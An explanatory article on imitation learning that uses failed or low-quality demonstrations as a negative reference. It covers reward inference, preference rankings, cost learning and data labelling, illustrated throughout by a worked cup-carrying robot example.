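# Low-quality demonstrations as a negative reference in imitation learning

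## What imitation learning is and how bad demonstrations enter it

Imitation learning is a family of methods for training a robot or a computer program from examples of behaviour. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes its aim as reproducing desired behaviour from expert demonstrations. It is useful because people can often show a task that they could not program. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. An early success was ALVINN, a 1988 project at Carnegie Mellon University. Its neural network, with one hidden layer of five units, learned to map camera images to driving actions and drove a vehicle across North America.

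Most work on imitation learning assumes that the demonstrations are good. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), for example, defines the expert as one or more "proficient agents". Real datasets also contain recordings of dropped cups, unsafe lane changes and beginners' attempts. These recordings can still be useful as a standard for what counts as worse behavior, and a set of bad demonstrations used this way is a negative reference. How much it helps depends on what it contains and how the training method uses it.

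### States, policies and visits

A state describes the situation at one moment. For a robot carrying a cup, it might include the position of the arm and the tilt of the cup. An action is what the robot does next. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions recorded in one run, and a policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks the robot's action in each state. A reward is a number attached to each state and action, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, often with later steps counting for less. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return, but in imitation learning nobody has specified the reward.

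Many of the methods compare policies by their visitation distribution, which records how often a policy meets each state-action pair. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, write it, in essence, as

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here P is the probability that the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor (1 − γ) makes the distribution sum to 1. Multiplying each entry by its reward and summing gives the expected return, up to a constant factor. Two policies with the same visitation distribution therefore have the same expected return under every reward function.

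### Cloning, inferred rewards and preferences

Behaviour cloning is supervised learning. Each recorded state is an input, the demonstrated action is the correct output, and training adjusts the policy until its actions match the demonstrated ones. The method needs no reward or trial and error. Its best-known weakness is covariate shift. As the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains, small errors carry the policy into states that the demonstrations seldom or never contain, and there it makes larger errors. For this reason, *Physical AI* warns that a low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy runs. Much depends on coverage, which is how much of the possible behaviour the demonstrations contain. Plain cloning also has no way to represent an action as wrong, so if the recordings include a spill, the policy learns to spill.

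Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that explains the demonstrated behaviour and trains a policy on that reward. Most algorithms alternate between updating the reward and updating the policy to maximise it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish learning "how" an expert solves a task from learning "why". Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that must cross a city quickly. A cloned policy copies the expert's turn at a particular junction, but has no guidance at a junction the expert never visited. A robot that has inferred a preference for fast roads with few stop signs can choose a route there too.

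The third approach starts from preference pairs: two trajectories and a label saying which is better. The label need not say by how much. To turn such labels into a reward, researchers commonly use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking by paired comparisons. If R_i and R_j are the returns of trajectories i and j, then

P(i preferred to j) = sigmoid(R_i − R_j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_i − R_j))).

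Equal returns give a probability of 0.5, and a return higher by 2 gives 0.88. Training chooses the reward function that makes the recorded labels most probable. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) point out in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* that this makes reward learning a supervised problem, so there is no need to solve a reinforcement learning task each time the reward changes.

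### A robot that carries a cup

The differences between these methods are easy to compute in a toy case. A robot has to pick up a cup and carry it, and every step it takes is one of four kinds. The good set holds runs by a careful operator, and the bad set holds runs by a careless one. The two middle columns of the table give the share of each kind of step in each set, which stands in for the visitation distribution. The last column is the natural logarithm of the good share divided by the bad share.

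| Kind of step | Good set | Bad set | ln(good / bad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: grasp | .50 | .50 | 0 |
| B: carry level | .48 | .10 | 1.57 |
| C: carry tilted and spill | .01 | .39 | −3.66 |
| D: throw | .01 | .01 | 0 |

The last column, read as a score, gets the main thing right by giving carrying level a positive number and spilling a large negative one. It also corrects a fault that Kim and colleagues find in maximum-likelihood reward estimates, which tend to favour whatever demonstrators do often. Grasping is the most frequent step in the good set, but it scores zero because the careless operator grasps just as often.

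Throwing also scores 0, but there is hardly any evidence behind that score, whereas there is plenty of evidence that the two sets agree on grasping. Suppose each set has 200 steps, including 100 grasps and 2 throws. One extra grasp in the bad set would lower the grasping score by about 0.01, while one extra throw would lower the throwing score by about 0.41. A score of 0 therefore gives almost no information when the behaviour is rare, which is dangerous when the behaviour is throwing a cup.

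The same column leads to the KL divergence, the usual measure of how far one probability distribution p is from another, q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x) / q(x)).

The measure is 0 when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. From the good set to the bad set, it is the average of the scores in the table, weighted by the good shares: .48 × 1.57 − .01 × 3.66, or about 0.72. In the other direction, the signs flip and the weights are the bad shares, which gives about 1.27. The measure is therefore not symmetric, and the choice of direction determines which mistakes count most. Most of the gap here comes from spilling, which makes up 39 per cent of the bad set but only 1 per cent of the good one.

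### Three uses for the same recordings

Someone who holds both sets can treat the careless runs as weaker examples and copy them with less weight. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026), a paper on robot imitation, lists several sources for the weights, including confidence scores and classifiers that estimate how expert-like a demonstration is. Gammelli and colleagues describe a cruder version, which keeps only the top few per cent of trajectories by return and clones those. Weighting makes sense where the weaker runs are mostly sound and good runs are scarce. In the cup example, though, it leaves many spills in the data. If the sets are equally large and each careless step counts a quarter as much as a careful one, the pooled data contain spills in 8.6 per cent of steps, against 1 per cent in the good set alone. A policy that copies the pool will spill far more often than the careful operator.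 Weighting single steps works better than weighting whole runs, because it can keep the steps where the careless operator carries the cup level and drop the spills, but a person or a model has to identify which steps are which.

The careless runs can also form the lower end of a ranking. Nothing in them is then an example to copy; their job is to earn less than the good runs. Take one run of 100 steps from each set, with exactly the shares in the table, and write r_B and r_C for the rewards of carrying level and spilling. The good run has 38 more level steps and 38 fewer spills. Grasps and throws cancel, so the difference in return is

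R_good − R_bad = 38 (r_B − r_C).

Even if carrying level is worth only 0.05 more than spilling, the Bradley-Terry model gives the good run an 87 per cent chance of being preferred. The pair shows that r_B should exceed r_C but does not constrain the other two rewards. Unlike weighting, a ranking indicates a direction of improvement, and a policy trained on the resulting reward may go further in that direction than the best run in the data.

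Finally, the bad set can mark behaviour to avoid. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, argue that much earlier work on mixed-quality data copies everything at different weights, which is wrong for an unsafe lane change or a harmful treatment plan. The difference shows up as a single sign. Earlier methods often minimise the divergence of the learned policy from the expert data plus some multiple of its divergence from the mixed data, so both terms pull. Hoang and colleagues minimise

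KL(d ‖ good) − α KL(d ‖ bad),

where d is the visitation distribution of the learned policy and α, the repulsion weight, sets the strength of the push away from the bad set. When α = 1, the terms containing ln d cancel. What remains is ordinary reinforcement learning with ln(good / bad) as the reward, which is the last column of the cup table. Other methods replace this ratio of frequencies with a distance from each set.

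A policy needs the good demonstrations as well as the bad ones to learn what to avoid. Half of the careless operator's steps are grasps, so a policy that avoided whatever is common in the bad set would avoid grasping before it avoided spilling, and would never lift the cup.

### Why a good set leaves the reward open

An expert who is optimal under the true reward is also optimal under many false ones. Gammelli and colleagues show this for rewards that are weighted sums of features such as speed or tilt, with weights w. The inferred reward has to give the expert at least as high an expected return as any other policy. Setting every weight to 0 meets this condition, because every policy then has an expected return of 0.

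The cup task has less trivial cases. If we ignore the careful operator's rare slips, the good set fits both a reward of 1 for every step and a reward of 1 for every step except a throw. The second reward doesn't penalize spilling. Over 100 steps, the careful run and the careless run from the bad set each earn 100 under the first reward and 99 under the second (50 + 48 + 1 for the careful run, 50 + 10 + 39 for the careless one). A label that ranks the careful run strictly higher therefore rules out both rewards. Methods that infer a reward from failures use the same fact.

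Brown and colleagues prove a more general version. In some tasks, an inferred reward can make the expert's policy optimal yet give equal returns to two other policies, even though one is far worse than the other. A ranking that includes those two removes the tie. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, each preference pair cuts the space of possible weights in two and rules out one side. If the cuts were random, about seven would remove 99 per cent of the ambiguity. Brown and colleagues concede that random cuts are infeasible to obtain in practice, and real ones can remove much less. In the cup example, every pair of runs with the shares in the table makes the same cut, r_B > r_C. More such pairs add no new constraint, so variety among the bad demonstrations matters more here than their number.

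Weaker demonstrators can also narrow the set of possible rewards in another way, which is easy to confuse with ranking. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, assume an optimal expert, weaker experts, and a known limit on how far each weaker expert's return falls below the optimal one's. In their two-state example, the optimal expert picks one action and the weaker expert picks another. The optimal expert's choice implies that its action has at least as high a reward as the other, and the weaker expert's choice implies that the gap between the two rewards cannot exceed the limit. A weaker expert adds no information if it behaves exactly like the optimal one, or if the limit is so loose that every possible reward satisfies it.

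A ranking gives a lower bound on the gap, and a limit of this kind adds an upper bound. From the ranking alone, the owner of the cup robot knows only that carrying level is worth more than spilling. Suppose the owner also knows that the careless operator loses at most 10 units of return per 100 steps. Then 38 (r_B − r_C) is at most 10, so carrying level is worth at most 0.26 more than spilling.

Kim and colleagues do not require an optimal expert. Each demonstrator's stated limit defines a set of permissible rewards, and the method keeps the rewards common to all the sets. They tested it in a simulated 20-by-20 grid with 20 teleporting portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use one portal and ignored the rest. They measured error as the gap between the return of the truly optimal behaviour and the best possible return, both under the inferred reward. This error fell from 0.389 with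 one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. For a standard maximum-entropy method, which fits one reward to the pooled data, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. The set-up favours the new method because the demonstrators' gaps in knowledge complement each other, but the result shows that uniformly mediocre runs can together identify a reward that none of the demonstrators fully achieves.

Even then, the limits alone do not exclude a constant reward. From the remaining rewards, Kim and colleagues choose the one that maximizes the gap between the demonstrators' average return and that of a baseline policy known or assumed to be much worse. The baseline is a simple negative reference. Their guarantees also require the stated limits to be true. If someone declares a demonstrator closer to optimal than it is, the method can reject the correct reward. Rankings carry the same risk when a label places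 the better run below the worse one.

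## Collecting and labelling the bad demonstrations

What a learner can infer from a bad run depends on how the run came about. If a beginner spills a cup while trying to carry it level, the right movement is probably close to the recorded one. There is no reason to think so if the demonstrator was asked to spill it. Labelling both runs only as "bad" discards this difference.

### Where the bad runs come from

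Researchers who teach robots by demonstration often discard failed attempts. In *Donut as I do*, Grollman and Billard (2011) kept them and had the robot deliberately avoid the person's mistakes. In *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, they argued that a sincere failed attempt shows both what to avoid and roughly what the person thought would work, so the robot should search nearby (Grollman and Billard, 2012). If the attempts differ, their spread suggests how widely to search.

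Their method fits bell curves to the speeds that people used in each state. A robot that learns from successes would pick the average speed. For failures, Grollman and Billard replace each bell curve with a distribution that has a hole in the middle:

D(x) = 2 N(x; μ, wide) − N(x; μ, narrow).

Both curves are centred on μ, the average of the failed attempts. With one moving joint and the most exploratory setting, the wide curve is twice as broad and half as high, so the difference at μ is zero. In the illustrated version, the most likely speeds are three standard deviations either side of μ. Where the attempts are very similar, the dip at μ disappears and the robot copies the person.

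They began with two single-joint tasks and collected two failed attempts at each. In one task, the robot had to flip a foam block at the edge of a table so it stood on end. They concluded that failures contain usable information, but that tasks with more dimensions would probably need extra information from the user.

The direction of the error is an obvious thing to label. Suppose someone tries the flip at 40 and then 60 degrees per second, and the right speed is 50. If the model treats the attempts as one cluster, the region it avoids is centred on the right speed, and the robot starts by trying about 20 or 80. If the first attempt were labelled too slow and the second too fast, the robot could search between them.

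Rai, de Chambrier and Billard (2013), in *Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems*, applied a related method to robot ping pong. Learning from human failures was faster than using a random strategy, especially in higher dimensions. This supports the idea that a failed attempt helps locate the right region.

Unsafe runs are a different case because the person may have done the task well, so the learner should copy the skill but not the violation. *SafeMIL*, a 2026 conference paper by Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, defines a bad run as one that earns a high return but breaks a safety limit. Driving fast through a red light would be an example. Such recordings often accumulate without planning, for example as accident records or as toxic chatbot replies that users report.

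When the bad demonstrations come from less skilled people, the label often describes the person rather than the individual run. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Arthanat and Begum, 2026) uses a benchmark in which six people at three skill levels recorded 300 runs of each task. A run from the lowest level may still succeed, so these runs are worse only on average, and treating them all as failures would overstate how bad they are.

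Researchers can also ask study participants to show what not to do. Staging lets researchers record a dangerous error under safe conditions, and the participant can say exactly which error they meant to show. Sojib and colleagues distinguish honest errors from demonstrations designed to fool the learner, and their method covers only honest errors.

### Failures made by software

Collecting failures on a physical robot is slow and can break things. In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) generate failures in a robot simulator instead. The software places an object and a container at random, proposes up to 50 ways to grasp the object and plans a collision-free movement. It divides the task into five phases: reach, grasp, lift, move and place. It produces a failure by disturbing the plan at a chosen point. Every moment of the run gets a progress score between 0 and 1.

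| Outcome | Disturbance | Progress score | Simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | None | Rises throughout | 2,303 |
| Collision | Collision avoidance off | Rises, then falls after impact | 2,511 |
| Miss | Grasp target shifted | Rises until the gripper closes on air, then falls | 2,603 |
| Fall | Random rotations during transport | Rises until the drop, then falls | 2,295 |
| Jitter | Small random joint movements | Follows progress, but scaled down | 2,514 |
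| Recovery | Collision, then a new plan | Dips, then rises again | 255 |

A disturbance does not always cause the intended failure. A shifted gripper may still catch the object, and without a check the run would be mislabelled as a miss. The software therefore checks each run and discards those that did not fail as intended. For a miss, the object must be almost exactly where it was before the attempt.

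Fang and colleagues combined these runs with three other datasets, for a total of 26,579, and trained a model to predict the progress score from camera images and a written instruction. Its average error was 0.081, compared with 0.230 for the best existing model they tested. The new model did better partly because only it had learned the labels' convention for how scores fall after a failure. On recordings from real robots, its error was 0.259.

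A more direct test of the bad examples is to train without any of them, which raised the error from 0.081 to 0.131. They make up about two thirds of the dataset, though, so some of the increase may come from having much less data to train on.

The model also helped a real robot arm learning by trial and error. Its success rate rose from 60 to 80 per cent at stacking cups and from 40 to 70 per cent at putting a ball in a basket. Each condition had only ten trials, so these gains of two and three successes are encouraging but could be luck.

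Synthetic failures cover only the errors that someone thought to program. Adding noise to a trained policy can also produce worse runs, and is a common way to make rankings.

### Whole runs, segments and single steps

A label can apply to a whole run, a segment or a single step. Labelling whole runs takes the least effort, since a person only has to look at the result. In the cup example, labelling a whole careless run of 100 steps "bad" mislabels 60 good steps, 50 from the grasp and 10 with the cup level. Labelling only the segment after the grasp would reduce the mislabelled steps to 10, and labelling each step could reduce them to zero.

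Comparing the bad demonstrations with the good ones partly fixes the problem, because grasps are equally common in both sets. But if the careless operator holds the cup by the rim and the careful one always uses the handle, the rim grasp appears only in the bad set. A model that compares the sets will then treat the rim grasp as a sign of failure, even though it may work just as well.

Step labels can miss the cause of an error, because the visible error may come long after it. If a cup slips because the grip was too loose, marking the moment of the slip leaves the loose grip unmarked. The progress scores in *DenseReward* have the same weakness. After the software shifts the grasp target, the arm is heading for the wrong place, but its score keeps rising until the gripper closes.

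Timing also helps with labelling. *TW-CRL*, a method for learning rewards from successes and failures, uses temporal information to find the states that matter most, including "trap states" from which the robot can no longer complete the task. The robot's actions after entering a trap make little difference, so the useful label is on the actions that led into it.

### Learning which steps are costly

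SafeMIL learns a cost for each step from labels on whole runs. It needs a small set of bad runs and a larger unlabelled set that contains both safe and unsafe runs. The name refers to multiple instance learning, in which labels apply to groups of items, called bags, instead of to single items.

Training repeatedly draws one bag of K runs from the bad set and another from the unlabelled set. A neural network gives every state-action pair a cost between 0 and 1. The score of a bag is the average total cost of its runs, with later steps discounted:

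Score = (1 / K) Σ_runs Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t).

The Bradley-Terry model then turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that the bad bag has the higher cost, and training adjusts the network to raise that probability.

The cup example shows how this produces step-level costs. Suppose half of the unlabelled runs are careful and half are careless. An average unlabelled run then has 50 grasps, 29 level steps, 20 spills and one throw. If we ignore discounting, the bad runs cost more by

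19 (c_spill − c_level).

Training can widen this gap only by penalizing spills more or level steps less. Grasps and throws cancel out, as they do when a ranking compares the two operators, so the whole-run label no longer penalizes grasping.

Large bags matter when safe runs are rare. If a share p of the unlabelled runs is safe, a bag of K contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.1, that is 10 per cent for a single run and 81 per cent for a bag of 16. Burnwal and colleagues use this to prove that the bad bag will probably have the higher true cost, assuming that all unsafe runs have about the same cost. In practice their costs differ, and unusually mild or severe unsafe runs could easily mask the effect of one safe run in a large bag. Large bags still help because their averages fluctuate less.

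The same averaging lets the method use short clips, even though a clip from a bad run may show only good behaviour. In the cup example, 128 single steps from the bad set would contain about 50 spills, and 128 from the unlabelled set about 26. On a simulated swimming task with bags of 128, Burnwal and colleagues found similar safety with clips of one, five and ten steps.

In the last stage, the policy clones only the unlabelled runs, with less weight on those with a high learned cost. Burnwal and colleagues tested this method, SafeMIL, on six simulated tasks, with 50 bad and 200 unlabelled runs. It was safer than the other imitation methods on the three tasks with speed limits and on one of the three navigation tasks. On another navigation task, a method based on ranked runs did better.

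These conditions make it easier to identify what determines a label, because safe and unsafe runs both earned high returns and differed mainly in whether they broke the limit. A bad set from beginners would differ from the good set in many other ways, and the learned cost function could reflect any of them.

### Weighting the decisions that mattered

Islam's (2026) dissertation, *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, deals with records from hospitals and a computer tutor, where nobody can repeat a case to see which decision caused a bad outcome. It first describes HALIDE, which ranks whole runs by quality and uses the ranks to weight the decisions in them.

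The results show why weak demonstrations need labels. On student data, a policy trained only on the better demonstrations predicted later decisions with an F1 score of 0.742, where 1 is perfect. A policy trained on both better and weaker demonstrations scored 0.716 without quality weights and 0.782 with them. Islam notes that having only four test splits limits the power of the statistical comparison.

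Adding more data did not always help, even when the data was weighted. On one of the hospital datasets, the best F1 score using only the better demonstrations was 0.722, while HALIDE scored 0.627 using all the data.

CCHAL, Islam's next method, replaces the single weight per run with a weight for each decision. It combines two estimates. One uses Bayesian inference to spread a run's quality rank over its decisions, according to how much each seems to have contributed to the outcome. The other compares successful and failed runs in similar situations and gives a decision more weight if the two groups acted differently. A run can go wrong at several points, and CCHAL can give each of them a high weight rather than looking for only one.

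Both operators grasp the cup in the same way, so the second estimate would give grasping little weight. It would give more weight to the motion after the cup is lifted, where the operators differ. The method then uses these weights to learn a reward from pairs of successful and failed runs.

Islam reports that CCHAL beat every baseline on two hospital datasets and on the student data. On the third hospital dataset, it matched the strongest baseline on two measures and beat it on two others. However, comparing demonstrations with failed runs doesn't expose mistakes that occur in both, such as both operators gripping the cup too loosely.

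A bad outcome may also have nothing to do with bad decisions. A patient can deteriorate despite the right treatment, and Islam warns that quality ranks may reflect differences in the mix of cases. If the failed runs come from sicker patients, the method may assign a low weight to sound treatment or learn to avoid it.

### Rescuing good steps from imperfect runs

Some of the most useful steps occur only in imperfect runs. For example, a careful operator who never tilts a cup never shows how to bring it upright again. In *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning*, Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024) identify such steps by the states they lead to.

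ILID trains a classifier to recognise states that resemble those in the good set. When an imperfect run reaches such a state, ILID keeps up to K of the actions that led there. The policy clones the good set, adding the kept actions only in states that the good set does not cover.

In most of the simulated walking and maze tasks, Yue and colleagues used one expert run and 1,000 imperfect ones. Other tasks used 10 or 25 expert runs. Their method, ILID, scored highest on 20 of 21 tasks. In the largest maze, it reached 39.8 on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the expert, while the next best method reached 4.8. On a one-legged hopping task, an older weighting method scored 78.3 and ILID scored 68.9.

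These results are strong evidence that similarity to the expert is too narrow a test of a good step. But steps that lead to an expert-like state can still be bad. Suppose the careless operator carries the cup tilted for three steps, spills, and then brings it upright. If K is 4 and the recorded state leaves out the spill, ILID keeps the tilted steps as well as the correction. If the state includes how full the cup is, ILID doesn't keep them, because a half-empty cup no longer looks like one from the good set.

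### Can smoothness stand in for quality?

Sojib and colleagues propose a label that needs no human judgement. Beginners who control a robot remotely tend to hesitate, overcorrect and shake, so the method looks for these signs in the path of the robot's hand. A Fourier transform splits the path into slow and fast oscillations. The metric adds up the power of all of them, over the three directions of space:

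W = Σ_directions Σ_frequencies |X(frequency)|².

A lower W is supposed to mean a smoother and better run. Calculating W for one dataset takes about ten seconds, while two competing methods take five or six hours to rank the same dataset.

Sojib and colleagues removed the worst-scoring half of the runs from two benchmark datasets and trained policies on the rest. Average success rose from 58 to 74 per cent, and success in one task recorded by non-experts rose from 31 to 86 per cent. They also asked five older adults to teach a robot to open a microwave. Removing the worst-scoring 40 per cent of each person's runs raised average success from 15 to 38 per cent and improved all five policies.

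The filtering clearly helped, but the formula may not measure smoothness. By Parseval's theorem, the total power over all frequencies depends on the number of positions and their squared values, not on their order. A hand that moves steadily through positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and one that jerks through 0, 2, 1, 3 both have a total power of 56. Only the distribution of that power differs, with 4 at the highest frequency for the first hand and 16 for the second.

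As written, W can penalise runs for being long or far from the origin of the coordinate system. Non-experts take longer, so duration could explain much of W's benefit. Sojib and colleagues show that W works better than path length or average jerk, but neither is the same as duration. A metric that counted only the fast oscillations would test the original idea better.

Even an accurate measure of smoothness would be the wrong criterion for many tasks. An operator can carry a tilted cup smoothly and spill all the way, when a sudden movement might prevent the spill. Other tasks, such as flipping a block or returning a ping-pong ball, require sudden movements. Sojib and colleagues deliberately ignore whether the run succeeded, and acknowledge that a smooth failure can pass.

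Their use of the metric also tolerates mistakes fairly well. If a filter removes a good run, the only loss is that run's data, but putting the same run in a bad set would teach the policy to avoid what it shows. Smoothness is a reasonable way to choose which runs a person should inspect, but a poor reason on its own to put a run in the bad set.

### What to record with each run

The label "bad" is much more useful with a few notes. A record for the cup robot might read: "Operator 2, honest attempt. Carry a full cup from counter to table. Kitchen, red cup, left camera. Spill at step 61; tilt began at step 52. Labelled by operator 1 from video."

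Recording the operator's name with each run lets researchers check whether the label reflects the quality of the run or only who made it. If one operator made every bad run, a model can separate the good runs from the bad by that operator's habits. Recording the task helps avoid comparing a difficult carry with an easy one.

The setting matters for a similar reason. If all the spills involve a red cup and all the careful runs a white one, colour is a nuisance feature, meaning one that differs between the sets but has nothing to do with quality. Recording good and bad runs with both cups fixes this, and the notes show which combinations are missing.

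Annotators should give a reason for each label that covers what happened, when it happened and, if known, what caused it, because "too fast", "spilled" and "took too long" call for different corrections. For an honest failure, it also helps to note the direction of the error. If the cause is unknown, annotators should record that, because a guess entered as a step label will look as certain as an observation.

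## Inferring a reward from successes and failures

The owner of the cup robot can use the labelled runs to look for a reward that explains why the careful runs are better than the careless ones. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016) presented what they believed was the first inverse reinforcement learning method to use both kinds of run. Their reward is a weighted sum of features, such as whether the cup is tilted, and the method learns the weights.

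### Matching the successes and avoiding the failures

Their method extends maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which works from the average of each feature in the good set. It looks for a policy with the same averages and, if several policies match, prefers the most random one, so that it assumes as little as possible about the expert. In each round of training, if the policy shows a feature more often than the good set does, the weight of that feature falls:

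change in success weight = −(step size) × (policy average − good average).

To use the failures, Shiarlis and colleagues give each feature k a second weight, θ_k. Write z_k for the policy's average minus the failed set's average. The method keeps the requirement to match the good set and maximises

entropy + Σ θ_k z_k − (λ/2) Σ θ_k².

The middle term rewards distance from the failed averages, and the last term penalises large weights. For a given distance, the best failure weight is

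θ_k = (policy average − failed average) / λ,

and the reward uses the sum of the two weights. Substituting θ_k back into the objective leaves a bonus of z_k² / (2λ). A squared distance grows in both directions, so the sign of the failure weight depends on which side of the failed average the policy is on.

One update in the cup example shows why this matters. The cup is tilted and spilling in .01 of the good steps and .39 of the bad ones. Suppose the current policy spills in .20 of its steps, the success weights start at 0 and the step size is 0.1. The success weight becomes −0.1 × (.20 − .01) = −.019. With λ = 1, the failure weight is .20 − .39 = −.19. Both weights correctly discourage spilling. The table adds two less favorable starting points.

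| Feature and policy average | Success weight | Failure weight, λ = 100 | Failure weight, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spilling, .20 | −.019 | −.0019 | −.19 |
| Spilling, .50 | −.049 | +.0011 | +.11 |
| Grasping, .40 | +.010 | −.0010 | −.10 |

A policy that spills in half its steps is clumsier than the careless operator, who spills in .39 of them, yet the failure weight moves the policy further from .39 by rewarding more spills. Grasping makes up .50 of the steps in both sets, so a policy that grasps in .40 of its steps should grasp more, but the failure weight pushes it away from .50. With λ = 1, the failure weight is larger than the success weight in both cases, so their total has the wrong sign. With λ = 100, the success weight is larger and the sign is correct.

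Shiarlis and colleagues therefore start with a large λ, which makes the method almost ignore the failures, and lower it every round until it reaches a floor. They say this improves stability, because success weights move in small steps while failure weights jump straight to their solution, which can make performance oscillate. The table suggests that starting with a large λ also gives the successes time to bring the policy to the right side of the failed averages. Once the policy grasps in half of its steps, the failure weight for grasping is zero, and the method no longer penalizes the careless operator's correct steps.

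### What the original experiments found

The main test used a simulated robot that had to reach a target on a grid while avoiding a moving obstacle. Shiarlis and colleagues wrote one reward to generate the good runs and another to generate the failures, then scored the learned policies under both. In the first of three situations, the good runs reached the target and avoided the obstacle, while the failures sought out the obstacle. In the second, the failures also sought out the target. In the third, the good runs ignored the obstacle, so only the failures carried information about it.

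In all three situations, adding failures gave a higher score on the good reward than maximum-entropy learning from successes alone. The third also showed a clear gain in avoiding failure, as the learned policy hit the obstacle less than the good runs did. Plots of the learned rewards from the first situation help explain the gains. The reward around the obstacle was flat when learned from successes alone but dipped when failures were added.

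The advantage remained when the good runs came from 2,000 starting states and the failures from only five. This is surprising because, in the equations, the failures have little effect once the policy matches the good set exactly. If both sets have the same starting states and features, an exact match also fixes the policy's distance from the failed averages. The bonus is then constant, so the failures can speed up training but cannot change its result. Shiarlis and colleagues compared the methods after 60 rounds, so part of the advantage may come from faster training. Failures can change the result if they come from other starting states or have their own features, which the method allows.

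The results were similar on a simulated factory task with 512 states. For a more realistic test, an expert steered a telepresence robot around people 47 times. The failed set contained 59 runs in a simulator, in which the driver deliberately ran into people, followed them or stood too close. Since nobody knew the true reward, Shiarlis and colleagues fitted a reward to each set, treated both rewards as the truth and generated new demonstrations from them. Adding failures substantially raised the score on the good reward but made little difference on the failure reward. No robot ran the learned policy. In every test, the rewards that generated the data were weighted sums of known features, as the method assumes, so the results give little evidence of how it copes with a missing feature.

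### Which rewards remain possible

Failures are most useful when many rewards are consistent with the successes. In *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Li and Zhang use failed grasps to divide the space of rewards into two halves and favour one. Kim and colleagues combine demonstrations from imperfect demonstrators with stated limits on how far they fall short, and work out how much such divisions can narrow the space of rewards.

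They scale rewards so that none is negative and all of them sum to 1 over the possible state-action pairs. The feasible reward set contains every reward r that satisfies

best return under r − return of demonstrator k under r ≤ ε_k, for every k.

Here ε_k is the stated limit for demonstrator k, and returns are averages weighted by the visitation distribution. Each new demonstrator adds a condition, so the set cannot grow. It shrinks only if the new demonstrator does worse than its limit allows under some reward still in the set.

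For example, suppose the existing demonstrators use ten state-action pairs. A reward of 0.1 on each of these pairs and 0 elsewhere makes every demonstrator optimal. A newcomer who spends 20 per cent of the time on other pairs earns 0.08 under this reward, a shortfall of 0.02. This rules out the reward only if the newcomer's stated limit on the shortfall is below 0.02. Otherwise the reward remains possible, however different the newcomer's behaviour is during that 20 per cent of the time.

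Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees about recovering rewards under which the true expert is optimal or nearly optimal. The first requires some weighted mixture of the demonstrators to come close to the expert's visitation distribution, with small stated limits on the demonstrators' shortfalls. The second doesn't need a near-optimal demonstrator, but it requires that, under every seriously wrong reward, at least one demonstrator looks worse than its stated limit permits. In practice, the demonstrators need to have different weaknesses, and the limits need to be close to their true shortfalls.

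Without an optimal demonstrator, the reward can only be recovered approximately. Suppose the limit on each demonstrator's shortfall is at least 0.1, and a candidate reward mixes 90 per cent of a constant reward with 10 per cent of any wrong reward. The constant part treats all policies alike, so no demonstrator's shortfall can exceed 0.1, and the mixture stays in the feasible set. But it ranks policies exactly as the wrong reward does, so a reward can produce only a small error in return and still order policies completely wrongly.

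Separation margins rule out many of these rewards. If the owner knows that the careful operator beats the careless one by at least 0.15, all the 90-to-10 mixtures are excluded, because they can't separate two policies by more than 0.1. Margins also add up along a chain. If A beats B by 0.1 and B beats C by 0.2, the reward must separate the best and worst possible policies by at least 0.3. A labelled failure helps by supplying the lower end of the chain.

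With another kind of margin, any action that no demonstrator took must score worse than the best available action by a set amount. This would discourage the robot from throwing the cup if nobody had thrown it, but it would also discourage a good shortcut that nobody had tried.

The experiments fit the theory. In an easier version of the portal grid, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, and the twentieth was optimal. The error fell from 0.428 to 0.002, while the maximum-entropy method's error fell from 0.594 to 0.330. Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic problems. Each of five demonstrators could use one calculation tool and made dummy calls in place of the other four. The learned score was higher for a correct answer than for a nearly correct one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent of the time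 with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32 per cent, worse than the 50 per cent expected from a constant reward.

The practical difficulty is finding the limits. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on validation data. This is workable, but it needs an independent measure of quality.

### Using a classifier as the reward

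We can't tabulate frequencies for camera images, but a neural network can learn to distinguish good steps from bad ones. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of steps from both sets of cup runs would give carrying level a .83 probability of being good, spilling .025, and grasping and throwing .5 each. Applying ln(p / (1 − p)) to these probabilities gives the scores in the cup table, so the network can supply them as a reward at every step.

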